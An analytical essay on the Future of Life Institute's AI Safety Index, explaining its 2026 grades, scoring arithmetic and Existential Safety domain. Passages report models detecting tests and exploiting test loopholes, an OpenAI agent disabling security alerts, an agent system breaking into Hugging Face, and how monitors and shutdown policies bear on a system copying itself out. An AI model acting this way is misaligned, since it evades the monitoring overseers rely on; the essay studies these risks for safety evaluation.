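# Can AI safety indices measure how prepared frontier developers are for existential risk?

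## What are AI safety indices, and what would preparedness mean?

An AI safety index is a published rating of AI companies by how well they manage the dangers of the systems they build. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), or the Index. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first edition in November 2024. The fourth edition, the latest as of 4 December 2026, came out in July 2026. For this Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, each a group of related evidence. Anthropic ranked first with a C+ overall. The highest grade in the Existential Safety domain was a D+.

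Graders can grade only what they can see, so that D+ does not by itself show that even the best companies are unprepared for a disaster, though they may be. Judging whether the Index measures preparedness requires a definition of preparedness that does not come from the Index.

### The companies, the risks and the paperwork

Most of the graded companies are frontier developers, which build AI systems at or near the highest capability available. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about existential risk from AI mostly have two routes in mind. One is catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a system to make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. The other is loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The second *International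 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes the first under malicious use and the second under malfunctions. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

"Catastrophic" is a much looser term than "existential", and its definitions vary widely. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. xAI uses more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" for death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety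 Frameworks*, set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion and concede that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Events at any of these thresholds would fall far short of extinction. Anthropic uses the statutory thresholds in one policy, but in another it reserves "catastrophic risk" for the extreme end, such as existential threats. A company could therefore be well prepared for a catastrophe as the law defines it but have no credible plan for the existential threats that the Index's domain title refers to.

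Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of company document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It usually includes "red lines", levels of risk at which the company must stop scaling or deploying a system until it finds a way to make the system safe. Frameworks have spread quickly, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A system card is a company's published report on a particular model, including the tests it ran and the limits it found.

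### Who rates the companies, and for whom

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to help policymakers and the public tell genuine safety measures from empty commitments. It also addresses the companies themselves. It argues that competition may reward them for putting profit over safety, and that comparing them publicly creates reputational pressure to put safety first.

Other bodies rate narrower things. SaferAI, a French research nonprofit, grades the companies' published frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a project of the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked what the companies do to avert extreme risks. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness. Some raters test models rather than companies, as Gray Swan does in the Frontier Hazard Tracker. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading models differ widely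 in how they behave as autonomous agents, and that openly downloadable models do worst.

Regulators also have reason to take an interest, because Alaga and colleagues expect that the law may one day require safety frameworks. Governments would then need people who can judge whether a framework is good enough, a skill that takes time to build. Alaga and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to catch "safety washing", where a company overstates how good its framework is. Officials meanwhile face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A letter grade can look like a way out of this dilemma, so it is important to be careful about what the grade means.

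Business buyers read the grades too. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) presented the Summer 2026 results as a question about vendors and warned that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in production. Developers may soon face assessors with more access than an index has. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

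### Preparedness as a conditional property

Preparedness is how likely a company's safeguards, decisions and organisation are to prevent a catastrophe from the systems it builds or plans to build. It depends on how capable those systems are. A company's preparedness can be high for this year's model and low for next year's, even if nothing at the company changes, because the same safeguards would have to withstand a more capable model.

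The Index's description of its Existential Safety domain is also conditional. It concerns companies' "preparedness for managing extreme risks" from systems that nobody has built yet and that may be as capable as people, or more so. Security researchers are used to thinking this way. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out five levels of protection for the know-how behind AI systems, each matched to a class of attacker. RAND offers the scheme as a tool for answering a "conditional question" and calls it descriptive rather than prescriptive. RAND can describe what it would take to resist a foreign intelligence service without forecasting whether one will attack.

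Preparedness differs from risk, and the two can move in opposite directions. Write *c* for a level of capability. Then, roughly:

risk from a company = sum over *c* of [chance that it builds a system of capability *c*] × [1 − its preparedness at *c*]

A company with no safeguards and a weak model may pose little existential risk, and less than a careful company at the frontier, because the first factor is close to zero wherever *c* is dangerous. Preparedness grades therefore don't necessarily rank companies by how dangerous they are. A reader who wants that ranking also needs to know how capable each company's models are.

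Preparedness also has separate parts. Alaga and colleagues ask whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company adhered to it, and separately whether the company will adhere to it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a framework would work 90% of the time if followed, and that under competitive pressure the company has a 50% chance of following it. The framework then provides protection 45% of the time, and the outcome otherwise depends on luck. Graders who look only at the quality of the text will miss the risk that the company won't follow it. Adherence is harder to estimate, and recent conduct suggests that it matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

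The "if" is also difficult because a company can only apply the right safeguards if it knows how capable its system is. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become harder to establish before release, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company might keep every promise in its framework and still act too late, because its tests missed the capability that should have triggered the safeguards.

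### Four things a grader might observe

Nobody can observe preparedness directly, so graders always assess one of four things: disclosure (what a company reveals about itself), commitment (what it promises to do), practice (what it does), or outcome (what happens as a result). Protection against the theft of model weights is a good example of how these differ.

Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring, so a theft can undo many of the developer's other precautions at once. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied for RAND how the weights could be protected. They identified 38 distinct lines of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Irregular, a security company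 whose chief executive was one of the co-authors, summarises the work in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Preparedness has an unusually clear meaning here. It is the likelihood that a developer could stop an attacker of a given strength from stealing the weights.

Companies rarely publish what they spend or do to protect their model weights, and they have a good reason not to, since details of their defences would help attackers. A lack of disclosure could therefore mean either weak security or sensible caution. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, across all its evidence, companies' control over what they reveal makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier labs are disclosing less, and that independent testing does not always confirm what developers do report.

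Commitments on weight security are easier to find. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to protect their models against theft, to name the kinds of attacker they mean to keep out, and to put in place security that does so. Google DeepMind assigns a security level, "SL2+", to the threshold at which a model would give dangerous help with cyberattacks. A grader can compare such promises, and can fairly mark a company down for making none. A promise to reach SL2 is some evidence of the company's plans, but no evidence that it has reached that level.

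Assessing a company's security in practice would require checking how many employees can copy the weights, whether an alarm goes off when a very large file leaves the network, and whether it went off the last time someone tried. A hired team of attackers could answer such questions in a few weeks, but the institute's researchers have no such access, and they say they cannot assess what companies invest in protecting weights. They instead grade how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. That is reasonable to grade, but it concerns whether a model could help an attacker and doesn't show how well the company protects its own systems. The institute adds that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

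That leaves the outcome, which is whether anyone steals the weights. A confirmed theft would be decisive evidence, but the absence of one is much weaker. Capable attackers may not have tried yet, or one may have succeeded without the company noticing.

The Index draws on all four kinds of observation, in different domains. The institute says that Risk Assessment covers assessments companies have carried out, rather than stated commitments, and that Current Harms covers demonstrated outcomes. Safety Frameworks is based on published policies, and Information Sharing is largely about disclosure itself. Disclosure is worth measuring in its own right because it lets other people check, which is why Alaga and colleagues give transparency and outside scrutiny a separate category in their rubric. But practice bears most directly on whether safeguards will hold, and outsiders see less of it than of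 the other three kinds, at least for weight security.

### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. Reliability is the degree to which the same evidence would get the same score from other graders, or from the same graders at another time. An index can have either without the other. If an index graded companies by the number of pages in their system cards, any two graders would agree perfectly, but the grade would measure almost nothing about safety. An index that asked a dozen experts for the chance that a state could steal a company's model weights within two years would be asking exactly the right question, but their answers might vary widely.

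Mistral, the French company that came last in Summer 2026, has in effect questioned the Index's validity. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, when asked about its F, said the Index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. The company would have a point about weight security, because a score for guarding weights that anyone can download would measure nothing. But that would not exempt it from the larger question of how prepared it is. A developer cannot recall an open model after release, so preparedness then depends almost entirely on what the developer found out beforehand. Openness also does not explain why a company has published no safety framework.

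Four tests can show how far to trust such an index. The first is whether its indicators, the single items that graders consider, cover everything the index is meant to measure. An index of preparedness with no information on the security of model weights is incomplete, however well it handles the rest. The second is whether graders agree when given the same evidence. Alaga and colleagues expect this to be a problem for their own rubric, because many of its criteria are difficult to measure objectively and neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart. One remedy they propose is a Delphi study, in which graders score alone, discuss their reasons and then score again. That should bring the scores closer together, though discussion can also lead graders to agree on a wrong score.

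A third test is whether separate ratings of the same companies agree. If they do, the result is less likely to reflect the quirks of one panel, provided that the ratings are independent. Two teams that read the same public documents will tend to agree even if the documents are inaccurate.

The last and most obvious test is whether the scores predict events. Credit ratings can be tested this way because borrowers default every year. An existential catastrophe has not happened, and if one did in its full form, there would be no later edition in which to correct the grades. Years without a catastrophe also provide little evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a badly prepared company has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a well-prepared one has a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 99 per cent for the first and 99.9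 per cent for the second. Ten such years in a row would shift the odds that a company is badly rather than well prepared by less than a tenth, despite the tenfold difference in risk.

Tests of whether the indices predict failures must therefore rely on lesser events. DW reported that in July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI then said its own models, including one it had not yet released, were behind the attack. Researchers can observe an incident like that and check whether earlier grades indicated a higher risk of it. The result will apply to existential risk only if companies that have small failures are also more likely to have the large one. That is plausible, but the number of known incidents also depends on monitoring, because a company that monitors its systems well will find and report more of its own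 failures than one that doesn't monitor them.

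## How does the Future of Life Institute turn evidence into a grade?

The institute produces each edition of the Index in four steps. It chooses the indicators, chooses the companies, collects evidence on each company, and gives that evidence to a panel of outside experts, who award the grades. The institute's staff don't grade the companies, but they decide what the experts read.

### Choosing the indicators and the companies

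The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, how openly it describes its methods for drawing those capabilities out, and whether it runs controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm. Three more indicators cover outsiders: independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.
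- Current Harms (9): results on four sets of safety benchmarks, protection against customers who retrain a model to strip out its safeguards, watermarks on AI-generated content, user privacy, the company's record on serious incidents, and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): how well the company's published framework identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and makes someone responsible for them.
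- Existential Safety (4): the company's strategy, research and internal monitoring for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (4): the company's legal structure, and three indicators on whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (10): whether the company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a specification of how the model should behave, whether it takes part in five voluntary initiatives, how it reports incidents and speaks about extreme risks, and how it engages with safety legislation.

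The institute carried over 35 of these indicators from the previous edition. The two new ones, on serious incidents and on military use, are both in Current Harms. The institute says its staff designed the indicators around what companies disclose and focused on points where they could tell the companies apart.

The institute chose nine companies partly by consulting Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It looked for companies that had released the most capable models, or had once done so and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, which the institute calls the top European AI company, was included for the first time. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in research towards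 superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

### Collecting the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from desk research. The institute's staff read system cards, research papers, company policies and blog posts, along with interviews and testimony by company leaders. They prefer the companies' own documents to second-hand accounts, but they also use journalism, which sometimes reveals practices a company has not disclosed. The cut-off date for evidence was 3 June 2026.

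Some of the evidence came from other organizations. SaferAI supplied its list of indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence behind its own ratings. The institute's panel did the scoring, but the Index and SaferAI's ratings are not fully independent because they share some evidence. For the Existential Safety domain, the institute used AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research and added newer papers and companies that the tracker had left out. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people in AI companies who want to report risks, helped analyze the whistleblowing policies.

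The second source is a survey, which the institute e-mailed to the companies on 20 April 2026. The stated number of questions is 35, but the headings of the survey's four parts add up to 34. By those headings, sixteen questions are about whistleblowing policies, six about testing by outsiders before release, three about internal deployment (a company's own use of its models), and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. For this edition, the institute added questions about whether the outside testers depend on the company financially or commercially.

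Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied to the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his team had contacted Mistral "many, many times", as NDTV reported. Not replying can lower a company's grade because reviewers have less evidence where there is little public documentation, and because answering the survey is itself one of the ten Information Sharing indicators.

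The staff arrange the evidence on grading sheets, one set for each domain. Each indicator has a definition, a reason for including it, and a table with a column for each company. The first indicator in Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including those related to biological and chemical weapons. In that part of the table, OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.5 lists nine sources of evidence, including evaluations by outside organisations and 350 unpublished questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. xAI's entry for Grok 4.1 lists five areas of knowledge that its tests covered. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

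These entries mostly summarise what the companies reported. OpenAI's entry, for instance, gives the company's reasons for treating GPT-5.5 as "High" but not "Critical" in biological capability. A reviewer can judge whether the tests were broad and the reasoning sound, but the staff have not rerun the tests. The benchmark results in Current Harms come instead from outside bodies such as Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. However, the sheets have no results for Meta's Muse Spark on any of the four sets of benchmarks, so reviewers had to grade Meta's record on current harms without them.

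The sheets also don't all cover the same version of a company's model. The Risk Assessment sheets describe Grok 4.1, the sheets on watermarks and privacy describe Grok 4.2, and the Stanford results are for Grok 4.3. This is hard to avoid when companies release models every few months and outside testers work to their own timetables. A domain grade therefore describes a company's recent conduct across several models.

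In the sheets, the staff also summarise the Chinese rules relevant to each domain, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments and a reviewer used to American practice might mistake that for indifference. They also list the obligations in the EU's code of practice and in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The institute tells reviewers to treat these as reference points, and compliance does not automatically earn a company a particular grade.

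### What the reviewers do

The panel received the sheets on 3 June 2026. Its seven members are computer scientists and governance specialists, and six of them served on the previous panel. Each reviewer grades only the domains that fit their expertise. In each of those domains, they give every company a letter grade from A+ to F and can add a short justification and recommendations.

Reviewers award the letter grades against written scales that describe absolute standards of performance. This is meant to keep a company from getting a B just because its competitors are worse, and there is no quota of good or bad grades. In Existential Safety, six of the nine companies received an F.

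Reviewers grade each domain as a whole, after reading the evidence on all its indicators and deciding for themselves how much each should count. A company's bug bounty and watermarks, for example, get no separate grades, although Axios's description of reviewers assigning grades across 37 indicators could suggest that they do. Suppose a company's internal tests deserve a B, but it allows no outside testing, which deserves an F. A reviewer who gives internal testing two-thirds of the weight would arrive at a C, while one who gives it one-third would arrive at a D, even though they agree on all the facts.

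A company's domain grade can differ widely from its result on any one indicator, as happened in Current Harms. On HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark scored from 0 to 1, Alibaba Cloud's model scored 0.98, the highest among the eight companies with scores, and Anthropic's scored 0.96. Yet Anthropic received a B- in the domain and Alibaba Cloud a C-. Other evidence favored Anthropic, including a clearly better average on the benchmarks collected by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. But outsiders cannot work out how much each piece of evidence counted, because each reviewer decides how to weigh the evidence and the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

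The institute lets experts choose their own weights so that they can emphasize whatever they consider most critical. This is reasonable, because with fixed weights a company could make up for a missing safeguard against bioweapons by publishing more system prompts, unless the weights were very well chosen. But it also means that nobody can trace a grade back to the facts that produced it. The institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistent grading.

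### From letters to a score

The rest is arithmetic. The institute converts letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade point averages:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

It then averages twice, first across reviewers and then across domains:

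domain score = sum of the reviewers' numbers ÷ number of reviewers who graded the domain

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

For example, if four reviewers gave a company a B-, a C+, a C and a D+ in one domain, the domain score would be (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0 + 1.3) ÷ 4, or about 2.08.

The second average is unweighted, as the Future of Life Institute stated most plainly in the Summer 2025 edition, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. If a reviewer weighted all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety would carry about 4 per cent of that reviewer's overall judgment, and each of the ten in Information Sharing less than 2 per cent. Adding two indicators to Current Harms left that domain's share of the total unchanged and reduced the weight available to the seven indicators already there.

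These are the grades for Summer 2026:

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
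| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Averaging the other six columns gives slightly different numbers from those in the last column. Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66.

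The institute probably averages the exact domain scores and rounds them down to letters only for display. It calls the letter values "grade boundaries", which suggests that a B- covers scores from 2.7 up to, but not including, 3.0. If so, Anthropic's letters are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90, which includes its published score of 2.66. The other companies' scores fit too. All nine published scores are higher than the average of the company's letters, by between 0.06 and 0.31 points, as expected if the institute rounded every domain score down.

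The overall grade follows the same rule, so it is the highest letter whose value the score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- than to a C+, but it is a C+ because it is below 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 misses a C+ by 0.02 and is a C. The institute's full report gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence, but its scorecard has the C that the rule implies. All thirty overall grades the institute has published since 2024 follow this rule.

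Rounding down hides the most detail at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral has five Fs and a D-, which would average about 0.12 if every F were a true zero. Its actual score is 0.33, so at least two of the Fs must stand for domain scores above zero, which means at least one reviewer gave Mistral a grade above F in each of those domains. Rounding can also change the order of companies. Z.ai's exact overall score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud's, even though their letter grades differ only in Governance & Accountability, where Z.ai has an F and Alibaba Cloud has a D-.

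### Four editions compared

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), used the same letter values as the later ones, so the overall scores from all four editions fit in one table. The first two editions list Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
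| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
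| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

A C in one edition may not mean the same as a C in another, even though the editions use a common scale. The institute cut the indicators from 42 to 33 after the first edition, and it has moved some between domains. For example, lobbying on safety regulation counted towards Governance & Accountability in Summer 2025, but by Winter 2025 a similar indicator on policy engagement was under Information Sharing. By then the institute had also dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, one from Gray Swan and one from the technology company Cisco, and added the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks. The safest comparison is between the last two editions, which share 35 indicators and six reviewers.

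Between those two editions, seven of the eight companies that appear in both lost points. The top three companies' scores fell only slightly, Anthropic's by 0.01, OpenAI's by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07. OpenAI's grade still dropped from C+ to C, because its score went from just above the C+ boundary to just below it. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as many points as OpenAI but kept its C.

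A company's total can also stay steady while its domain grades change. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic had a B in Risk Assessment and an A- in Information Sharing. By Summer 2026 these had fallen to a C+ and a B+, but its grades in the other four domains had all risen, and the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out.

Meta was the only company whose score rose in Summer 2026, from 1.10 to 1.32. Its grades improved in four domains and fell in Current Harms. Meta has improved in every edition since 2024, when it came last with 0.65. It also moved from sixth place to fourth, but it would have done so even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9.

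xAI went the other way, from fourth to seventh. Its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65, slightly below where it had started in 2024. Its grades fell in four domains, most sharply in Information Sharing, from a C to a D, and in Governance & Accountability, from a D to an F. The remaining two, Current Harms and Existential Safety, were already Fs.

DeepSeek's score has changed the most. It rose from 0.37 in Summer 2025 to 1.02 in Winter 2025, then fell to 0.47 in Summer 2026. The drop was spread over four domains, and in two of them, Risk Assessment and Governance & Accountability, DeepSeek went from a D to an F.

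## How much of the Index concerns existential risk?

Existential Safety is one of the Index's six equally weighted domains and contains four of its 37 indicators. More than a sixth of the Index probably concerns existential risk, because other domains also cover catastrophic risks. Still, Fortune overstated the share when it called the Winter 2025 edition "an existential safety index" in the headline of Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025).

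### The four Existential Safety indicators

The first indicator is whether a company has published a concrete, credible strategy for managing catastrophic risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute expects a strategy to include a technical plan for alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and control (containing it if it doesn't). It also expects the company to say when it would halt development and how it would build defences that could withstand an attack by a state. The company should also explain how it would govern AI this capable once it exists, including how to stop insiders from using it to seize political power.

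Staff at the Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy of this kind at any of the nine companies. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the staff instead listed research agendas and updates to safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's agenda has two lines of defence against a misaligned system, one in the model and one in the security around it. It proposes basing deployment decisions on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low. Z.ai said it had an internal strategy that it had not published. The staff also looked for numerical limits on the chance that alignment or control would fail, and found none.

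All of this is evidence of what companies have committed to do rather than what they do. Z.ai's answer shows that a company can have a plan that graders never see.

The second indicator, internal monitoring and control, is closer to a safeguard. It concerns how a company detects and stops misbehaviour by models its own staff use. The institute wants plans tied to specific capability levels and doesn't count general statements about monitoring. It also wants published methods for testing the controls and a procedure for investigating possible scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

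OpenAI had the most concrete evidence. It runs a monitor that reads the conversations, written reasoning and actions of its standard internal coding agents and alerts the company to anything suspicious. Z.ai reported in the survey that it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and edits or regenerates suspicious outputs as they appear. Anthropic promised to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems. Google DeepMind said it would add safeguards if it judged the remaining risk from internal use unacceptable, and Meta promised regular assessments. The staff found no public plan at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

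OpenAI's monitor is already in use as a safeguard, but the grading sheet has no figure for how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. Such monitors can fail for mundane reasons. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that turned off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications.

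Commitments to monitor have since become more common. On 29 September 2026, almost four months after the cut-off for evidence, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls on models during training and deployment. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the accord doesn't seem to go much further than the companies' existing commitments.

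The evidence for the third indicator, technical safety research, is mostly a count of publications from 2023 to the end of May 2026 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4. The other four companies had none. The count measures research inputs, so a paper showing that a safety method fails counts as much as one showing that it works, whether or not the company uses the method. The reviewers evidently considered more than the count, since Google DeepMind had 12 more papers than OpenAI but received a lower grade.

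The last indicator is support for outside researchers through mentoring, money or access to models. Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an alignment research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship and usually gives approved researchers $1,000 in credits for using its models. These are also inputs rather than safeguards, though they may be valuable.

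In the domain about extinction, the institute also counts openly released models as a form of deep access for researchers, which helps Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The same release counts against a company in the Current Harms domain, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Both judgments are reasonable.

### Six Fs out of nine

To get an A in this domain, a company needs a comprehensive strategy based on evidence, with "quantitative safeguards" and research plans for preventing loss of control. A B requires clear technical pathways that are likely to prevent catastrophe. A company with a basic strategy and few measurable safeguards gets a C, and one with vague or incomplete plans gets a D. An F means the company has no credible strategy and "lacks safeguards or increases catastrophic-risk exposure".

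Applied literally, this scale would have ruled out an A for every company, because none had published a numerical safety plan. It might also have ruled out the D+ that Anthropic and OpenAI each got. Several reviewers said the two companies were racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, and were risking an irreversible loss of control. That sounds like increasing exposure to catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got Fs.

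The institute says the top three scored above the rest only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. If so, differences in grades in this domain mainly reflect companies' inputs. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Six of the nine companies got an F in Existential Safety, so a buyer or an official can't use the grade to tell whether Meta is better prepared than Mistral. Of the 36 possible pairs of companies, only 20 have different grades in this domain, the fewest of any domain. In Safety Frameworks, 34 do.

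The evidence for Meta and Mistral was quite different. Meta had nine safety papers and had added loss of control to its framework, with two scenarios for how it might happen. It had also replaced an instruction to stop at its most dangerous threshold with one to develop the model "with Mitigations". Mistral had no published strategy, monitoring plan or safety papers. The Future of Life Institute had also given Meta an F in the December 2025 edition, so the unchanged grade reflects neither Meta's new work on loss of control nor its removal of the instruction to stop.

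The Fs may still be right, since every company can fail on an absolute scale. If no company could control a system more capable than its own staff, a panel that spread out the grades to make the ranking more informative would mislead readers. The grades in this domain give a clear assessment of the industry as a whole, but they are much less useful for choosing between companies or tracking small improvements.

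### Is detection prevention?

The panel also criticised the methods companies rely on. One reviewer objected to treating interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a primary safety strategy, because "detection is not prevention". Detection alone does not prevent harm, but a company that detects a problem early enough can act to prevent it.

If a system would attempt a hundred harmful actions and a monitor has a 99 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance that any succeed depends on what the company does after a catch. If the company blocks each attempt it catches but keeps the system running, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, assuming that the misses are independent. If the company permanently shuts the system down after the first catch, the chance is 1 per cent, because the system succeeds only if the monitor misses its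 first attempt. A company's willingness to stop is therefore at least as important as its monitoring, and four of the leading companies have weakened their commitments to pause.

The reviewer's objection is also much stronger against safeguards that apply only after a model has acted. OpenAI's framework lists several possible safeguards against misaligned models, including human approval before an agent acts and later review of its logs. Approval can stop an action beforehand. By the time anyone reviews the logs, the system may already have copied itself to a computer outside the company, and the review can't undo that.

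The same reviewer complained that interpretability would catch only "most" problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set a goal of tools that reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If "most" means 99 per cent of instances of every problem, such tools could be very useful, as the example shows. But if it means every instance of most kinds of problem, a model with one of the other kinds could misbehave a hundred times without being detected.

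The third complaint was that a focus on a model's internals leaves out how people use the model. This would be a good argument against a company that relied on interpretability alone, but it is weaker against OpenAI, which monitors what agents do, or Google DeepMind, whose second line of defence is outside the model.

The panel's criticism of alignment depends partly on how the term is defined. One reviewer thought alignment was arguably working "too well" when chatbots flattered vulnerable users or helped with cyberattacks. That is true if alignment means doing what the user wants, but if it means pursuing the goals the developer intended, these cases are failures of alignment and a reason to do more work on it.

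### How closely the other five domains bear on catastrophe

Risk Assessment is the closest, because it concerns whether a company would know that it had built something dangerous. The domain covers tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and reviewers also considered tests for scheming and autonomous AI research. They found large gaps in even the leading companies' testing. No company had run a controlled trial of whether its graded flagship model helps people do harm, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

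Safety Frameworks comes next, because it covers what a company has said it will do when its tests find a dangerous capability. Anthropic's B- here is well above its D+ in Existential Safety. The two grades could both be right, since a framework can be adequate for the next model but not for a system far beyond human ability. Existential Safety, Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks together make up half of the overall score. Half is a better estimate than a sixth of how much of the Index deals mainly with extreme risks.

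Governance & Accountability relates to existential risk less directly. A company's legal structure affects who can block a profitable but dangerous release, and whistleblower protections affect whether outsiders would hear about it. The Information Sharing indicators vary more in relevance. Telling governments about serious incidents could help contain a disaster, as could candour from company leaders about extreme risks. Publishing system prompts or answering the institute's own survey would help much less.

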